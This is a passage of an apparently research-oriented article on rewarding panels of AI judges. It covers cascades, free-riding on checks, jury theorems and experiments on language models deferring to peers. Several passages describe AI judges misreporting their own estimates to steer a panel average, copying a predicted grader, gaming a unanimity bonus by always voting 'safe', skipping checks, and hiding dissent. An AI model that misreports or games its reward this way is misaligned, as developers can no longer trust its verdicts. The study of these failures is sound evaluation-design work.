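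The best response could be extreme. In one task, 3 of the 10 shared flips and 6 of the 10 private flips were heads, so the best forecast was 45. Nine programs would all forecast 30. To bring the average of the ten forecasts up to 45, the participant would have had to answer 180, but the scale ended at 100.

When participants were paid for their own accuracy, their forecasts were on average where they should have been. When they were paid for the accuracy of the group's average, their forecasts moved towards their private evidence by 4.5 points in groups of 5, 6.5 points in groups of 10 and 3.8 points in groups of 30. The differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. Most adjustments were smaller than the best response, and some participants moved the wrong way. This suggests that people partly understood what the shared reward required, in a task that made it unusually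 obvious.

In a second study, Peker put one person with private evidence in a group with nine people who had none. Paying for the group's average could again lead the informed person to exaggerate. A contest among ten informed people with a prize only for the winner had no significant effect.

The same behaviour would make an AI judge's scores misleading when read individually. A judge that has learned to correct for the other judges may report 85 when its evidence supports 65. This makes the panel's average more accurate, but a developer who takes the 85 as that judge's own estimate will be wrong. The panel's average will also be wrong if the developer later replaces the other members.

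### Pay for staying together

*How collective reward structure impedes group decision making* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sounds like evidence against shared rewards. In its experiment, 150 people played 30 rounds of a computer game in which they moved across a board and chose one of four leaders to follow. A program controlled the leaders, but participants believed they were other players with inside information. Following the best leader earned 20 cents in 80% of rounds, and following another earned 10 cents in 90% of rounds. Following either of the other two earned 20 cents, in 45% of rounds for one and 20% for the other.

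Some participants played alone, and others played in groups of six where each player kept what they found. Both learned to follow the best leader. In the remaining groups, the game multiplied each reward by the number of players who arrived at the same place. These groups mostly followed the dependable leader and followed the best leader less often as the game went on.

Because of the multiplier, a player who leaves a group that has chosen badly can expect to earn less. If all six players follow the dependable leader, each can expect 54 cents a round. A player who switches alone to the best leader can expect 16 cents. If all six switched together, each could expect 96 cents, but the players had no way to discuss switching.

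The multiplier also made the leaders hard to compare. A player's reward each round depended on how many others had come along, so a high payment could come from following a good leader or just from being in a large crowd. Ritter and colleagues scored how well each participant had chosen and compared the scores with earnings. The correlation was 0.87 without the multiplier but –0.03 with it, so participants with the multiplier could learn almost nothing about their choices from what they earned. The researchers considered other explanations, but the groups with the multiplier changed leaders for about as long as the others and didn't stay closer together.

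This reward is closer to an agreement reward than to a shared verdict reward, because staying together increased the pay whether or not the group had found the best leader. The result therefore matches what Hung and Plott found under their third rule. A shared verdict reward would have paid every member for the quality of the group's choice, with no bonus for unanimity. Each member's reward would still depend on what the others do, which makes it harder to learn from.

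### Do AI judges meet the same conditions?

All these findings come from studies of people. Participants in the cascade and forecasting experiments had their own evidence, got it almost for free, and answered to an experimenter who could establish the truth. They also knew beforehand how they would be paid.

AI judges often lack evidence of their own, because they usually read the same item and tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges, for example, had little new information to give one another. When judges share errors, copying lowers accuracy less, because voting independently would not have raised it much. In the earlier example that mixed ordinary and misleading questions, a very large panel that votes separately approaches 80% accuracy. If its members answer in turn and copy as described above, it reaches about 78%. For judges with the same individual accuracy of 70% but independent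 errors, the difference was more than 15 percentage points.

The effect of seeing popular answers also depends on how many members share a bias. In *The Dark Side of the Vote*, Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2015) studied majority votes in groups where some people were biased. According to the abstract of a talk on the experiment (MS2Discovery, *The Dark Side of the Vote*), information about which choices were popular improved decisions when a minority was biased and made them worse when a majority was. AI judges with a common blind spot resemble the biased majority on questions where the blind spot matters.

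A shared verdict reward gives a judge reason to emphasize evidence that the others lack, but the judge has to be able to identify that evidence. Peker's participants saw the shared and private flips separately on the screen, but a language model that finds a solution unconvincing can't easily tell whether the other judges have the same impression. Developers could make this easier by giving each judge different documents, tools or parts of the work to check. They can also rule out cascades by collecting every judge's first answer before showing any of them, which is easy to do with software.

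The experimenters could establish the truth, but people training AI judges can do so only where they have a reliable answer key. If the grader is another model and the judges can predict its opinion, they earn more reward by following that prediction than by following their own evidence. On questions that the grader gets wrong, a shared verdict reward then works like Hung and Plott's conformity rule, with the grader in place of the majority. The problem is worse if the grader is the panel's own majority, because then every verdict counts as right. Experiments that train models on agreement test how much damage this does.

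People also learned their pay rule from instructions and could change their behaviour at once. A model in training has to discover by trial and error that honest disagreement can increase its reward. In the five-judge example, disagreeing honestly raises the third judge's chance of a reward by 8.4 percentage points on about a fifth of questions, and only if later judges don't copy. The training algorithm has to detect this small effect in rewards that mostly reflect what the other four judges did.

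The condition that AI judges are least likely to meet is that a private signal takes little effort to get. Drawing a marble takes a second, and Hung and Plott's participants had their clues before they decided whether to use them. A judge that checks a long proof or a large program has to work for its private signal. The experiments show that people with a shared reward will use evidence they already hold, which is easier than finding it.

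## Why might a member stop checking for itself?

When judges are rewarded for the collective verdict, one judge can free-ride on the others' checking. Whether this benefits the judge depends on how often a single vote decides the verdict and whether the judge can see what the others have answered.

### The gain from checking

Suppose a judge can check a piece of work, in which case it is right with probability *p*, or guess, in which case it is right half the time. Under an own-accuracy reward, checking raises its expected reward by

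*p* − 1/2.

Under a shared verdict reward, its vote matters only when it is pivotal, so the gain is

(*p* − 1/2) × the probability of being pivotal.

With *p* = 0.7, checking raises a judge's expected reward by 0.2 under the own-accuracy reward, whatever the size of the panel. Under the shared reward and majority rule, a judge's vote decides the verdict only when the others split evenly. In a panel of three, this happens 42% of the time if the other two check, so checking raises the judge's expected reward by 0.084. In a panel of eleven, if the other ten check, they split evenly with probability 252 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁵, or 10.3%, and the gain falls to 0.021.

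Suppose each check subtracts 0.05 from a judge's reward. If judges are rewarded for their own accuracy and can't see one another's answers, they all check. With a shared reward, all the judges in a panel of three or five check, but in a panel of seven the gain from checking is only 0.037, so at least one judge does better by guessing.

If the judges all use the same strategy, each checks just often enough to make checking and guessing equally good. A judge that checks with probability *s* is right with probability 0.5 + 0.2*s*. In a panel of seven, the other six then split evenly with probability 20 × (0.25 − 0.04*s*²)³. Checking and guessing are equally good when 0.2 times this probability equals 0.05, which gives *s* ≈ 0.67. The table gives *s* for other panel sizes.

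| Judges | Gain if all the others check | How often each judge checks | Panel accuracy | Accuracy if all checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.084 | always | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 0.053 | always | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 7 | 0.037 | 67% of the time | 77.3% | 87.4% |
| 9 | 0.027 | 37% of the time | 67.8% | 90.1% |
| 11 | 0.021 | never | 50% | 92.2% |

In the panel of eleven, a judge gains at most 0.049 from checking, even if the other ten all toss coins, so nobody checks and the verdict is no better than a coin toss.

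The formula assumes that the two answers are equally likely. If 70% of the work were safe, a judge rewarded for its own accuracy could be right 70% of the time by always answering "safe", and evidence that is 70% reliable would not raise its accuracy. A developer can avoid this by training judges on a balanced mixture of safe and unsafe work.

### When answers are visible

The own-accuracy reward performs well in this example only because the answers are hidden. Suppose three judges answer in turn and the first checks. The second will be right 70% of the time whether it copies the first or checks for itself, because a single contrary signal would only cancel the first judge's answer. The third judge is in the same position if it knows that the second copied. If checking takes even slight effort, both will copy.

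With a shared reward, visible answers do no harm here. The second judge still gains 0.084 by checking, because a disagreement prompts the third judge to check and break the tie. If the first two agree, the third can't change the verdict, so it saves the effort of checking.

| Reward | Answers hidden | Answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Own-accuracy reward | All three judges check; the panel is right 78.4% of the time | Only the first judge checks; 70% |
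| Shared verdict reward | All three judges check; 78.4% | The first two check, and the third only if they disagree; 78.4% |

So free-riding depends on what the judges can see as well as on what earns them a reward. When judges are rewarded for their own accuracy, a panel of eleven is right 92.2% of the time if the answers are hidden and 70% if they are visible. Not every skipped check lowers accuracy, though. Under the shared reward, the third judge sometimes skips its check, and the panel reaches the same accuracy with an average of 2.42 checks instead of three.

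### Can a panel be too large?

Mukhopadhaya (2003) used numerical examples in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* to show that when attention takes effort, a larger jury can be less accurate, the reverse of Condorcet's conclusion. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005) re-examined the result in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, using an example in which an attentive juror is right 75% of the time, paying attention lowers a juror's payoff by 0.1, and inattentive jurors abstain. Mukhopadhaya had assumed that a jury in which nobody paid attention always got the verdict wrong, and on that assumption three jurors are best. Bag and colleagues let such a jury toss a coin instead. Accuracy then falls with every juror added, from 75% for a single juror to about 71% for three, each of whom pays attention only 42% of the time.

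These figures assume that all jurors behave alike. Bag and colleagues pointed out other equilibria, in which some jurors never pay attention and the rest behave like a smaller jury. Adding inattentive jurors then does no harm. The attentive jurors would prefer to share the effort more widely, but the inattentive ones are happy to avoid it, so no equilibrium is better for everybody.

The same distinction could help the panel of eleven. If judges that haven't checked can abstain instead of tossing a coin, each checks about 21% of the time, and the panel is right 72% of the time instead of 50%. If five judges check and the other six abstain, the panel is right 83.7% of the time. None of the six has a reason to check and vote too, because a sixth vote could change the result only by turning a one-vote majority into a tie. Copies of one model would need different instructions to divide the work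 this way.

*A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, committee members choose whether to pay for evidence and then pool what they find. A committee's performance is the value of its decision to everyone affected, minus the cost of the evidence. The best committee has a limited size, but any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, does better than one two members smaller than the best size. In one example, the best size is 12, so a committee of 100 would still do better than a committee of ten.

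Their theorem requires the value of additional evidence to decline in a particular way. Koriyama and Szentes proved that this does not happen when evidence has only two possible values, as the judges' evidence does in the example above. Evidence that varies in strength can satisfy the condition, because a member with unusually strong evidence may change a decision that the others had nearly settled. The theorem is therefore more reassuring for a panel whose members exchange detailed findings than for one that counts yes-or-no votes.

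### Voting rules that encourage checking

The voting rule affects each judge's incentive to check the work as well as how the panel uses the evidence. Under the unanimity rule described earlier, a judge whose two colleagues vote honestly does best by always voting "unsafe", so it has no reason to read the work, even if reading takes no effort. Persico showed in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004) that a rule requiring near-unanimity to overturn the default decision can be best only if each member's evidence is accurate enough. As Koriyama and Szentes explain, one member's vote rarely decides the outcome under unanimity, but it does so more often as the evidence improves.

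According to *Information Acquisition in Committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007), the best rule sometimes deliberately wastes evidence. Suppose each judge in a panel of seven must either always check or never check, and checking lowers a judge's payoff by 0.0375 but adds only 0.0370 in return. Under majority rule, not all seven will check, and the panel is right 83.7% of the time, no better than a panel of five. If the designer announces that the verdict will follow the minority in 18% of 4–3 votes, all seven have reason to check, and the panel is right 85.1% of the time. The threat works because a judge that skips its check makes a 4–3 vote more likely.

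The advantage in this example disappears if judges can skip checks at random. Each would then check about 99% of the time under ordinary majority rule, and the panel would be right 87.1% of the time. Gerardi and Yariv show that distorted rules can still be best in other cases where members randomize. Such a rule works only if the designer actually returns the less likely answer after a close vote, which few users of an AI panel would accept. A developer could apply the rule only to the rewards during training and use ordinary majority rule afterwards, but judges that kept learning after the switch would have less reason to check.

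### Teams and shared output

Free-riding also happens outside voting. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members produce something together but can't observe one another's effort. A member that receives a third of the output gains only a third of what its extra effort produces but does all of the extra work, so it stops working too soon. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the central result is that when effort is hidden and the members' shares must add up to the output, no way of dividing the output generally leads to the efficient amount of effort.

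Three judges who had to divide a reward of 1 would have this problem. Each would give up 0.05 to check and gain only 0.028 from it, instead of 0.084. None of them would check, even though all three do when each receives the full reward.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can pay the team's members more or less in total than they produce. The developer of an AI panel is already in this position. Training rewards are numbers, not money from a fixed budget, so every judge can receive the full reward for a right verdict. The only part of the free-rider problem that remains is that each judge has just a small chance of changing the verdict.

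Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014), in *Effort and Performance*, tested how people respond when their decisions are less likely to count. Participants chose among options, each of which paid $20 if a randomly drawn bead was one of that option's colours. They knew how many beads of each colour there were, so finding the best option took only arithmetic, though the harder tasks required a lot of it. Some participants worked alone. Others were in groups of three but worked separately, without talking. One randomly chosen member's decisions determined the pay of all three.

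People in these silent groups chose the best option in 67% of tasks, compared with 72% for people working alone. On the most complex tasks, the figures were 47% and 65%. The researchers attributed the gap to free-riding, since each person's work had only a one-in-three chance of counting and harder tasks demanded more effort. They inferred effort from the quality of the choices rather than measuring it directly. They found that the free-riding occurred mainly among men.

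A third set of participants discussed the tasks in groups of three and jointly made the best decision in 87% of them. These groups did about as well as their most capable member would probably have done alone. They shared their pay too, but they could see who was contributing, and every decision counted. Besedeš and colleagues introduced these differences all at once, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from effort and how much from exchanging ideas.

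### What does checking cost a model?

A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so checking has no downside for it unless training makes longer work less rewarding. The most direct way to do this is a penalty on length, which developers may add to keep models fast and cheap to run. If each *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model writes, reduces the reward by 0.00005, a check that takes 1,000 tokens reduces it by 0.05.

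A fixed limit on time or length also discourages checking. A judge that must assess ten solutions in one limited answer can examine one of them closely only by neglecting the others and giving up the reward it could have earned on them. Rewards for something other than the verdict have a similar effect. If a debater's reward also depends on how clearly it writes, it may earn more by using its words to polish the explanation than to verify a calculation.

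When none of these applies, the classical argument for free-riding doesn't apply directly either. Any positive gain is then enough to justify checking, so a judge in a panel of eleven should check even though it gains only 0.021. Training may still fail to teach the judge to check, because detecting the benefit takes roughly 30 times as many questions as it would if the judge were rewarded for its own accuracy. This may contribute to the "lazy agents" that researchers have found in trained teams.

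Language models also contribute less to a group for reasons other than saving effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tests of eight widely used models that were told to maximize the group's success. Senders lost nothing by passing on information, but some models still withheld it. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models begin to abandon their own reasoning for the group's when they face about two peers. The models in these studies weren't being trained on the outcome, so the free-rider argument doesn't explain their behaviour, and changing how effort is rewarded or penalized might not correct it.

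### How to keep members checking

The simplest remedy is a smaller panel. At a checking cost of 0.05, five judges with a shared reward outperform seven, nine or eleven in the table above. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) similarly found that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only their joint output. But to choose the best size, a developer has to know roughly what a check costs and how reliable it is, and both may change during training.

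A larger reward for a right verdict can keep a larger panel checking. If each of the eleven judges earned 2.5 for a right verdict instead of 1, checking would raise each judge's expected reward by 0.051, just more than the 0.05 length penalty for the check. Reducing the length penalty by 60% would have the same effect, since only the ratio of reward to penalty matters. A developer could also penalize each judge for the panel's average length instead of its own. A judge's check would then add only 0.05 / 11, or about 0.005, to its own penalty, and all eleven would check. However, these changes give the judges less reason to be brief when a longer check isn't useful.

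Hiding answers is essential under an own-accuracy reward because it prevents copying, but the case for it is weaker under a shared reward. Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, analysed juries that vote secretly without discussion, where attentive jurors learn the truth for certain and the others guess. Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, compared these juries with ones that pool what they know before voting. The table uses an attention cost of 0.1 and assumes that all jurors behave alike.

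| Jurors | Attention, secret vote | Attention, discussion | Accuracy, secret vote | Accuracy, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 55% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 52% | 33% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| 9 | 27% | 18% | 80.6% | 91.8% |
| 15 | 8% | 11% | 62.4% | 91.1% |

Jurors who expect a discussion are less attentive in all but the largest of these juries, because they can rely on someone else's attention. But with discussion, one attentive juror is enough to give everybody the right answer, whereas a secret ballot needs a majority of right votes. The secret ballot is better only for the jury of three, though when attention takes less effort it is also better for somewhat larger juries. An AI judge that has checked can seldom prove to the others that it is right, so discussion would probably help AI panels less than it helps these juries.

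Collecting all the first answers before revealing any prevents cascades, but a judge can still submit a careless answer and wait for the others to correct it. Guha's jurors likewise decide how closely to follow the case before they discuss it, and they follow it less closely because they expect a discussion. A developer can discourage this carelessness by rewarding the accuracy of the first answers separately.

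Members can also be paid for reaching a clear majority. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022), in *Appointed learning for the common good*, studied committees whose members all receive the same payment, which depends only on how many votes separate the two alternatives, so nobody has to know which alternative was right. If members can learn the truth for certain with finite effort, a large enough bonus for unanimity makes it an equilibrium for all of them to do so, because anyone who gathers too little evidence risks breaking the unanimity.

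The bonus may have to be large. In one example with five members, it is 4.25 times the value of a right decision, and there is still a second equilibrium in which each member gathers only enough evidence to be right about 74% of the time. The scheme also depends on members voting according to their evidence. Gersbach and colleagues assume they do, arguing that anonymous members would find it hard to collude. But a unanimity bonus rewards agreement, so copies of a single model could earn it by always voting "safe".

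Random audits avoid this weakness because they compare a judge's answer with the truth. Suppose each of the eleven judges keeps the shared reward and also has a 15% chance of being audited on each question, with the audit giving a reward of 1 if its own answer is right. The audit adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to the gain from checking, which brings it to just over 0.05, and all eleven check. The answers have to stay hidden, or the judges can pass the audit by copying.

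Developers might hope to reduce the number of audits by also comparing judges with one another. *Peer-prediction* schemes try to encourage honest work by rewarding people according to how their reports relate to their peers' reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proved that, under natural conditions, combining audits with any of several well-known peer-prediction schemes requires more access to the truth than audits alone. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), however, cites evidence that when people already work fairly hard, peer prediction can respond to changes in their effort about as well as audits of 20% of tasks. These results concern people or idealized agents, and AI judges that make the same mistakes would often confirm one another's errors.

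When a panel votes on questions with an answer key, auditing each member's vote needs only the key already used to grade the verdict. Audits are harder when members contribute arguments or partial checks, which the answer key doesn't cover. A developer can still plant known errors in some of the work and reward the members who find them.

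## Do today's language models defer to one another, and does naming the payoff help?

Language models often change their answers after seeing other models' answers, even without training on a group reward. Some of these changes would happen anyway, because a model asked the same question twice may give different answers. Most of the evidence comes from models answering exam questions rather than judging other models' work.

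### Answer, read, revise, vote

In the usual experiment, several models first answer the same question separately. Each then receives its own answer and the others' answers, often with the others' reasoning, and writes a new one. After one or more rounds of this, the majority answer becomes the verdict. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although the models have no assigned sides and no judge to persuade.

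A debate should be compared with a plain vote on the models' first answers, which takes much less computation. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made this comparison in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, using ten groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models. The models answered 100 questions from each of three tests and revised their answers twice. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy for seven groups on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and for four groups on grade-school mathematics. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but losses outnumber gains 21 to 9.

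When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it.

### Why does an answer change?

A model may change its answer because a peer's argument persuades it, because of how many peers disagree, or because its answer was unstable from the start. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes by having each model give a second answer under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

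The main experiment used five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of the questions that the researchers could analyse, giving 5,200 copy-question pairs. The table counts each pair once, in the first row that applies.

| What it took to change the answer | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
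| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37%) | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 960 (18%) | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing the peers' reasoning too | 487 (9%) | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The 37% in the first row would look like conformity in an experiment that only counted changes after a debate. The figure varies between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. It also depends on the wording of the request. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

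Among the pairs that stayed the same when the model reconsidered alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after the model saw only the answers. This result comes closest to isolating the pressure of peers' numbers. Switching isn't always a mistake, since a peer's answer is evidence, and here it corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong.

Persuasion by argument was no more reliable. In cases the researchers had chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, it adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw the answer alone and 87% of the time when it also saw a plausible but false explanation. The two other models they tested were harder to mislead, but false explanations also made them adopt wrong answers more often.

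This influence did not make the group's verdict more accurate than reconsidering alone did. A majority vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. The vote was right 77.35% of the time after the models reconsidered alone, and also after they read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 verdicts and made 107 correct ones wrong. Individual models did become more accurate on the disputed questions (45.9% instead of 42.2%), so, as in the information cascades described earlier, listening to others helped the members without helping the group.

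For the models most likely to switch answers, Hao and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to think independently. It reduced harmful and helpful switches alike and produced no detectable gain in accuracy. Less deference helps a panel only when the answer being deferred to is wrong.

### Giving in without changing its mind

A model that states the majority's answer may still be working out something that contradicts it. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Once the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. How often the model gave in ranged from 8% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

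Ni and Zou decoded each model's internal activity just as it began its new answer, producing a ranked list of the words they estimated it was ready to produce. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the original intermediate fact (Spain, in the example) appeared among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 22 and 24 points for two other models and 3 for Llama. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer from it, the difference was 25 to 43 points across all four models. The models could therefore derive the fact from the question alone, even while giving an answer that conflicted with it.

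Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief, and their result doesn't establish that the model "knows" its new answer is wrong. It does mean that a unanimous final round can overstate how much of the panel's evidence supports the verdict. Deference in the experiment was also sensitive to the setup. Qwen3.5-4B deferred 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't.

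Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked for the same gap in what models write. Besides each model's public answer, they collected a private one through a separate query that promised to show it to nobody. They also worked out when a discussion can rescue a group that is almost entirely wrong at first. Suppose a member with the right answer states the majority's answer instead with probability *c*, and having done so adopts it privately with probability *a*. Let *γ* be the net rate at which members who state their own answers and see dissent move from wrong to right. The correct minority grows only if

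(1 − *c*) × *γ* > *c* × *a*, which means *c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, for example, the group can recover only if members withhold their dissent less than 55% of the time.

In tests of nine models, instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and groups that withheld less gained more from discussion. Instructions to value cohesion had the opposite effect. But when Mansuri and colleagues tested four models and forced every dissenter to speak up, only GPT-4o-mini's groups benefited, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less but were more likely to also adopt the majority's answer in private. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful.

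According to *Herd Behavior* (2025), models switch answers most often when they are unsure of their own and their peers seem confident. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticizes that experiment for giving the model a tally of its peers' choices, which makes the purpose of the test easy to recognize. When it replaced the tally with a round-table discussion, the herding became much weaker and sometimes disappeared. Conformity rates measured in one format therefore may not apply to a panel that uses another.

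### When does discussion beat a plain vote?

The clearest gains come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. To work out everyone's role, the models first proposed complete solutions, then discussed one character at a time. The share of puzzles the groups solved rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight.

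In such puzzles, a model can check a peer's argument against the clues, which is much harder when it has misremembered a fact. The comparison favors debate, however, because Wu and colleagues compared final answers with first answers, rather than with answers the models had reconsidered alone, and because a stronger model broke ties.

Models rarely resisted a wrong majority. When they began a round in one, the best model ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time and the worst 3.6%. Models that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Moving from a wrong majority to the right answer predicted a group's success better than any other kind of change.

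Dissenters are usually wrong, though, so a panel can't just side with them. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. After two rounds, they were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Choosing the right side every time would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. But when another language model read the debates and decided which side to believe, it spoiled more verdicts than it corrected. A small statistical classifier did better. It used features such as whether the dissenter kept introducing new arguments, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct.

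### Does naming the payoff help?

Wynn and colleagues suspected that their models were agreeing with one another by default, as chatbots tend to do with users. Political scientists had found that paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias, so the researchers told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize its total payoff. They repeated this goal when they asked each model to revise its answer after reading the others.

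Naming the payoff did not significantly reduce how often a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, no matter how many peers agreed with it. In many cases these switches became more common.

This doesn't prove that models ignore payoffs, because the ordinary prompt already asked them to answer "as accurately as possible" and the payoff added little information. The payoff also rewarded each model for its own accuracy, which can make deference the better choice, as it did for the third judge in the earlier cascade. A model in Wynn's experiment is in a similar position when both of its peers disagree with it, and the payoff gives it no reason to keep its answer unless it can tell that they are wrong.

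A shared reward for the panel's verdict would give a model a different reason to dissent, because its dissent might help the others reach the right verdict. No one appears to have published an experiment in which a panel of language models was told about such a reward and tested for whether they deferred less, so it is unknown whether this would help.

The nearest test concerns free-riding. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a game in which a model can either complete a small task of its own or accept a deduction from its reward to discover a danger that threatens its partner. The discovery makes the team succeed, and the model receives a stated share of the team's reward. With the partner's behaviour fixed, the model gains from looking for the danger only if its share exceeds the value of its own task (0.35) plus the deduction. If the deduction is 0.10, for example,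 the share must exceed 45%.

Three of the five models switched close to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just too small and always paid when it was just large enough. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly when asked about them. In some of their explanations, the models gave priority to protecting the partner. Describing a team payoff can therefore change whether a model does costly work, but the model's earlier training can outweigh that description. The game has no vote and no peers' answers to copy, so it doesn't show whether models defer to one another.

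Naming a payoff can also backfire. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Luna had to label people's occupations from texts that didn't reveal them, so the correct response was that it could not tell. It gave an unsupported label 17.0% of the time. Offering payment for definite answers raised this to 29.3%. Threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy, which was meant to encourage care, also raised it, to 25.7%. A judge told that its panel loses pay for wrong verdicts might likewise be less likely to say that the evidence is insufficient.

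Direct instructions seem to work more reliably than incentives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that urging could make models' writing better or worse, but that offering outcomes the models had "preferred" in other tests made no reliable difference. Mansuri and colleagues likewise changed how often models withheld dissent just by asking them to be honest. More dramatic stakes don't help, at least when they set models against each other. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), extreme competitive pressure made debates less accurate and less reliable.

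### Judges that make the same mistakes

Even if judges never defer to one another, a panel gains little from voting when they all make the same mistakes. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how much their mistakes overlap. Each judge gets a 1 for every question they answer wrong and a 0 for every question they answer right, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' scores. It is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if all the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions.

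If each judge's marks have variance *v*, the average of *n* judges' marks has variance *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. The average of *m* independent judges would have variance *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges, which came from seven model families, had an average error correlation of 0.391. They therefore counted as

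9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the same thing in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using the task that matters most here, deciding which of two AI answers is better. The table shows results on 400 such comparisons.

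| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The strongest judges, frontier models from three different companies, shared more of their errors than the small models did. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how difficult each question was for the small models hardly changed the correlation among the frontier models, which suggests that the overlap isn't just a result of their missing only the hardest or most misleading questions.

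The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel has, not how accurate it is. The panel of the three strongest judges had the fewest effective votes but was still the most accurate. Accuracy also depends on the pattern of errors. In the earlier example that mixed ordinary and misleading questions, the error correlation was 0.19, so a very large panel had about 5.2 effective votes, yet it was less accurate than five independent judges.

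### What happens as the team grows

Discussion can make the members even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this in teams of up to 30 models in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The title refers to a classic finding that each person contributes less as a group grows. The models' answers became more redundant, but not because the models were saving effort, so the comparison is only an analogy.

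Bertalanič and Fortuna started from the formula for effective votes but let the correlation depend on the team's size *N*, as ρ = *c* × *N*^(−*β*). If *β* is 0, the correlation stays at *c* at any team size, and the effective size can't exceed 1 / *c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, though more slowly than the team. They fitted *c* and *β* to teams of two, three and five, then predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5% for their main model.

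On hard mathematics problems, *c* was 0.57 and *β* nearly 0 when copies of one model debated, so even a team of 30 had an effective size of about 1.8. When each copy saw and revised only its own earlier answer, *c* was 0.34 and *β* was 0.25, and 30 copies had an effective size of about 6. These figures measure the variety of the answers, and agreement on a right answer also counts as redundancy, so a low effective size isn't in itself a failure.

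The accuracy figures are therefore more informative. Accuracy on the mathematics problems started at about 10% and rose by 18.2 percentage points when the copies revised alone and by 16.4 when they debated. When the researchers replaced the peers' answers with answers to unrelated questions, the effective team size was almost the same as when the copies revised alone. As in Hao's experiment, most of the benefit that researchers might credit to debate came from answering again.

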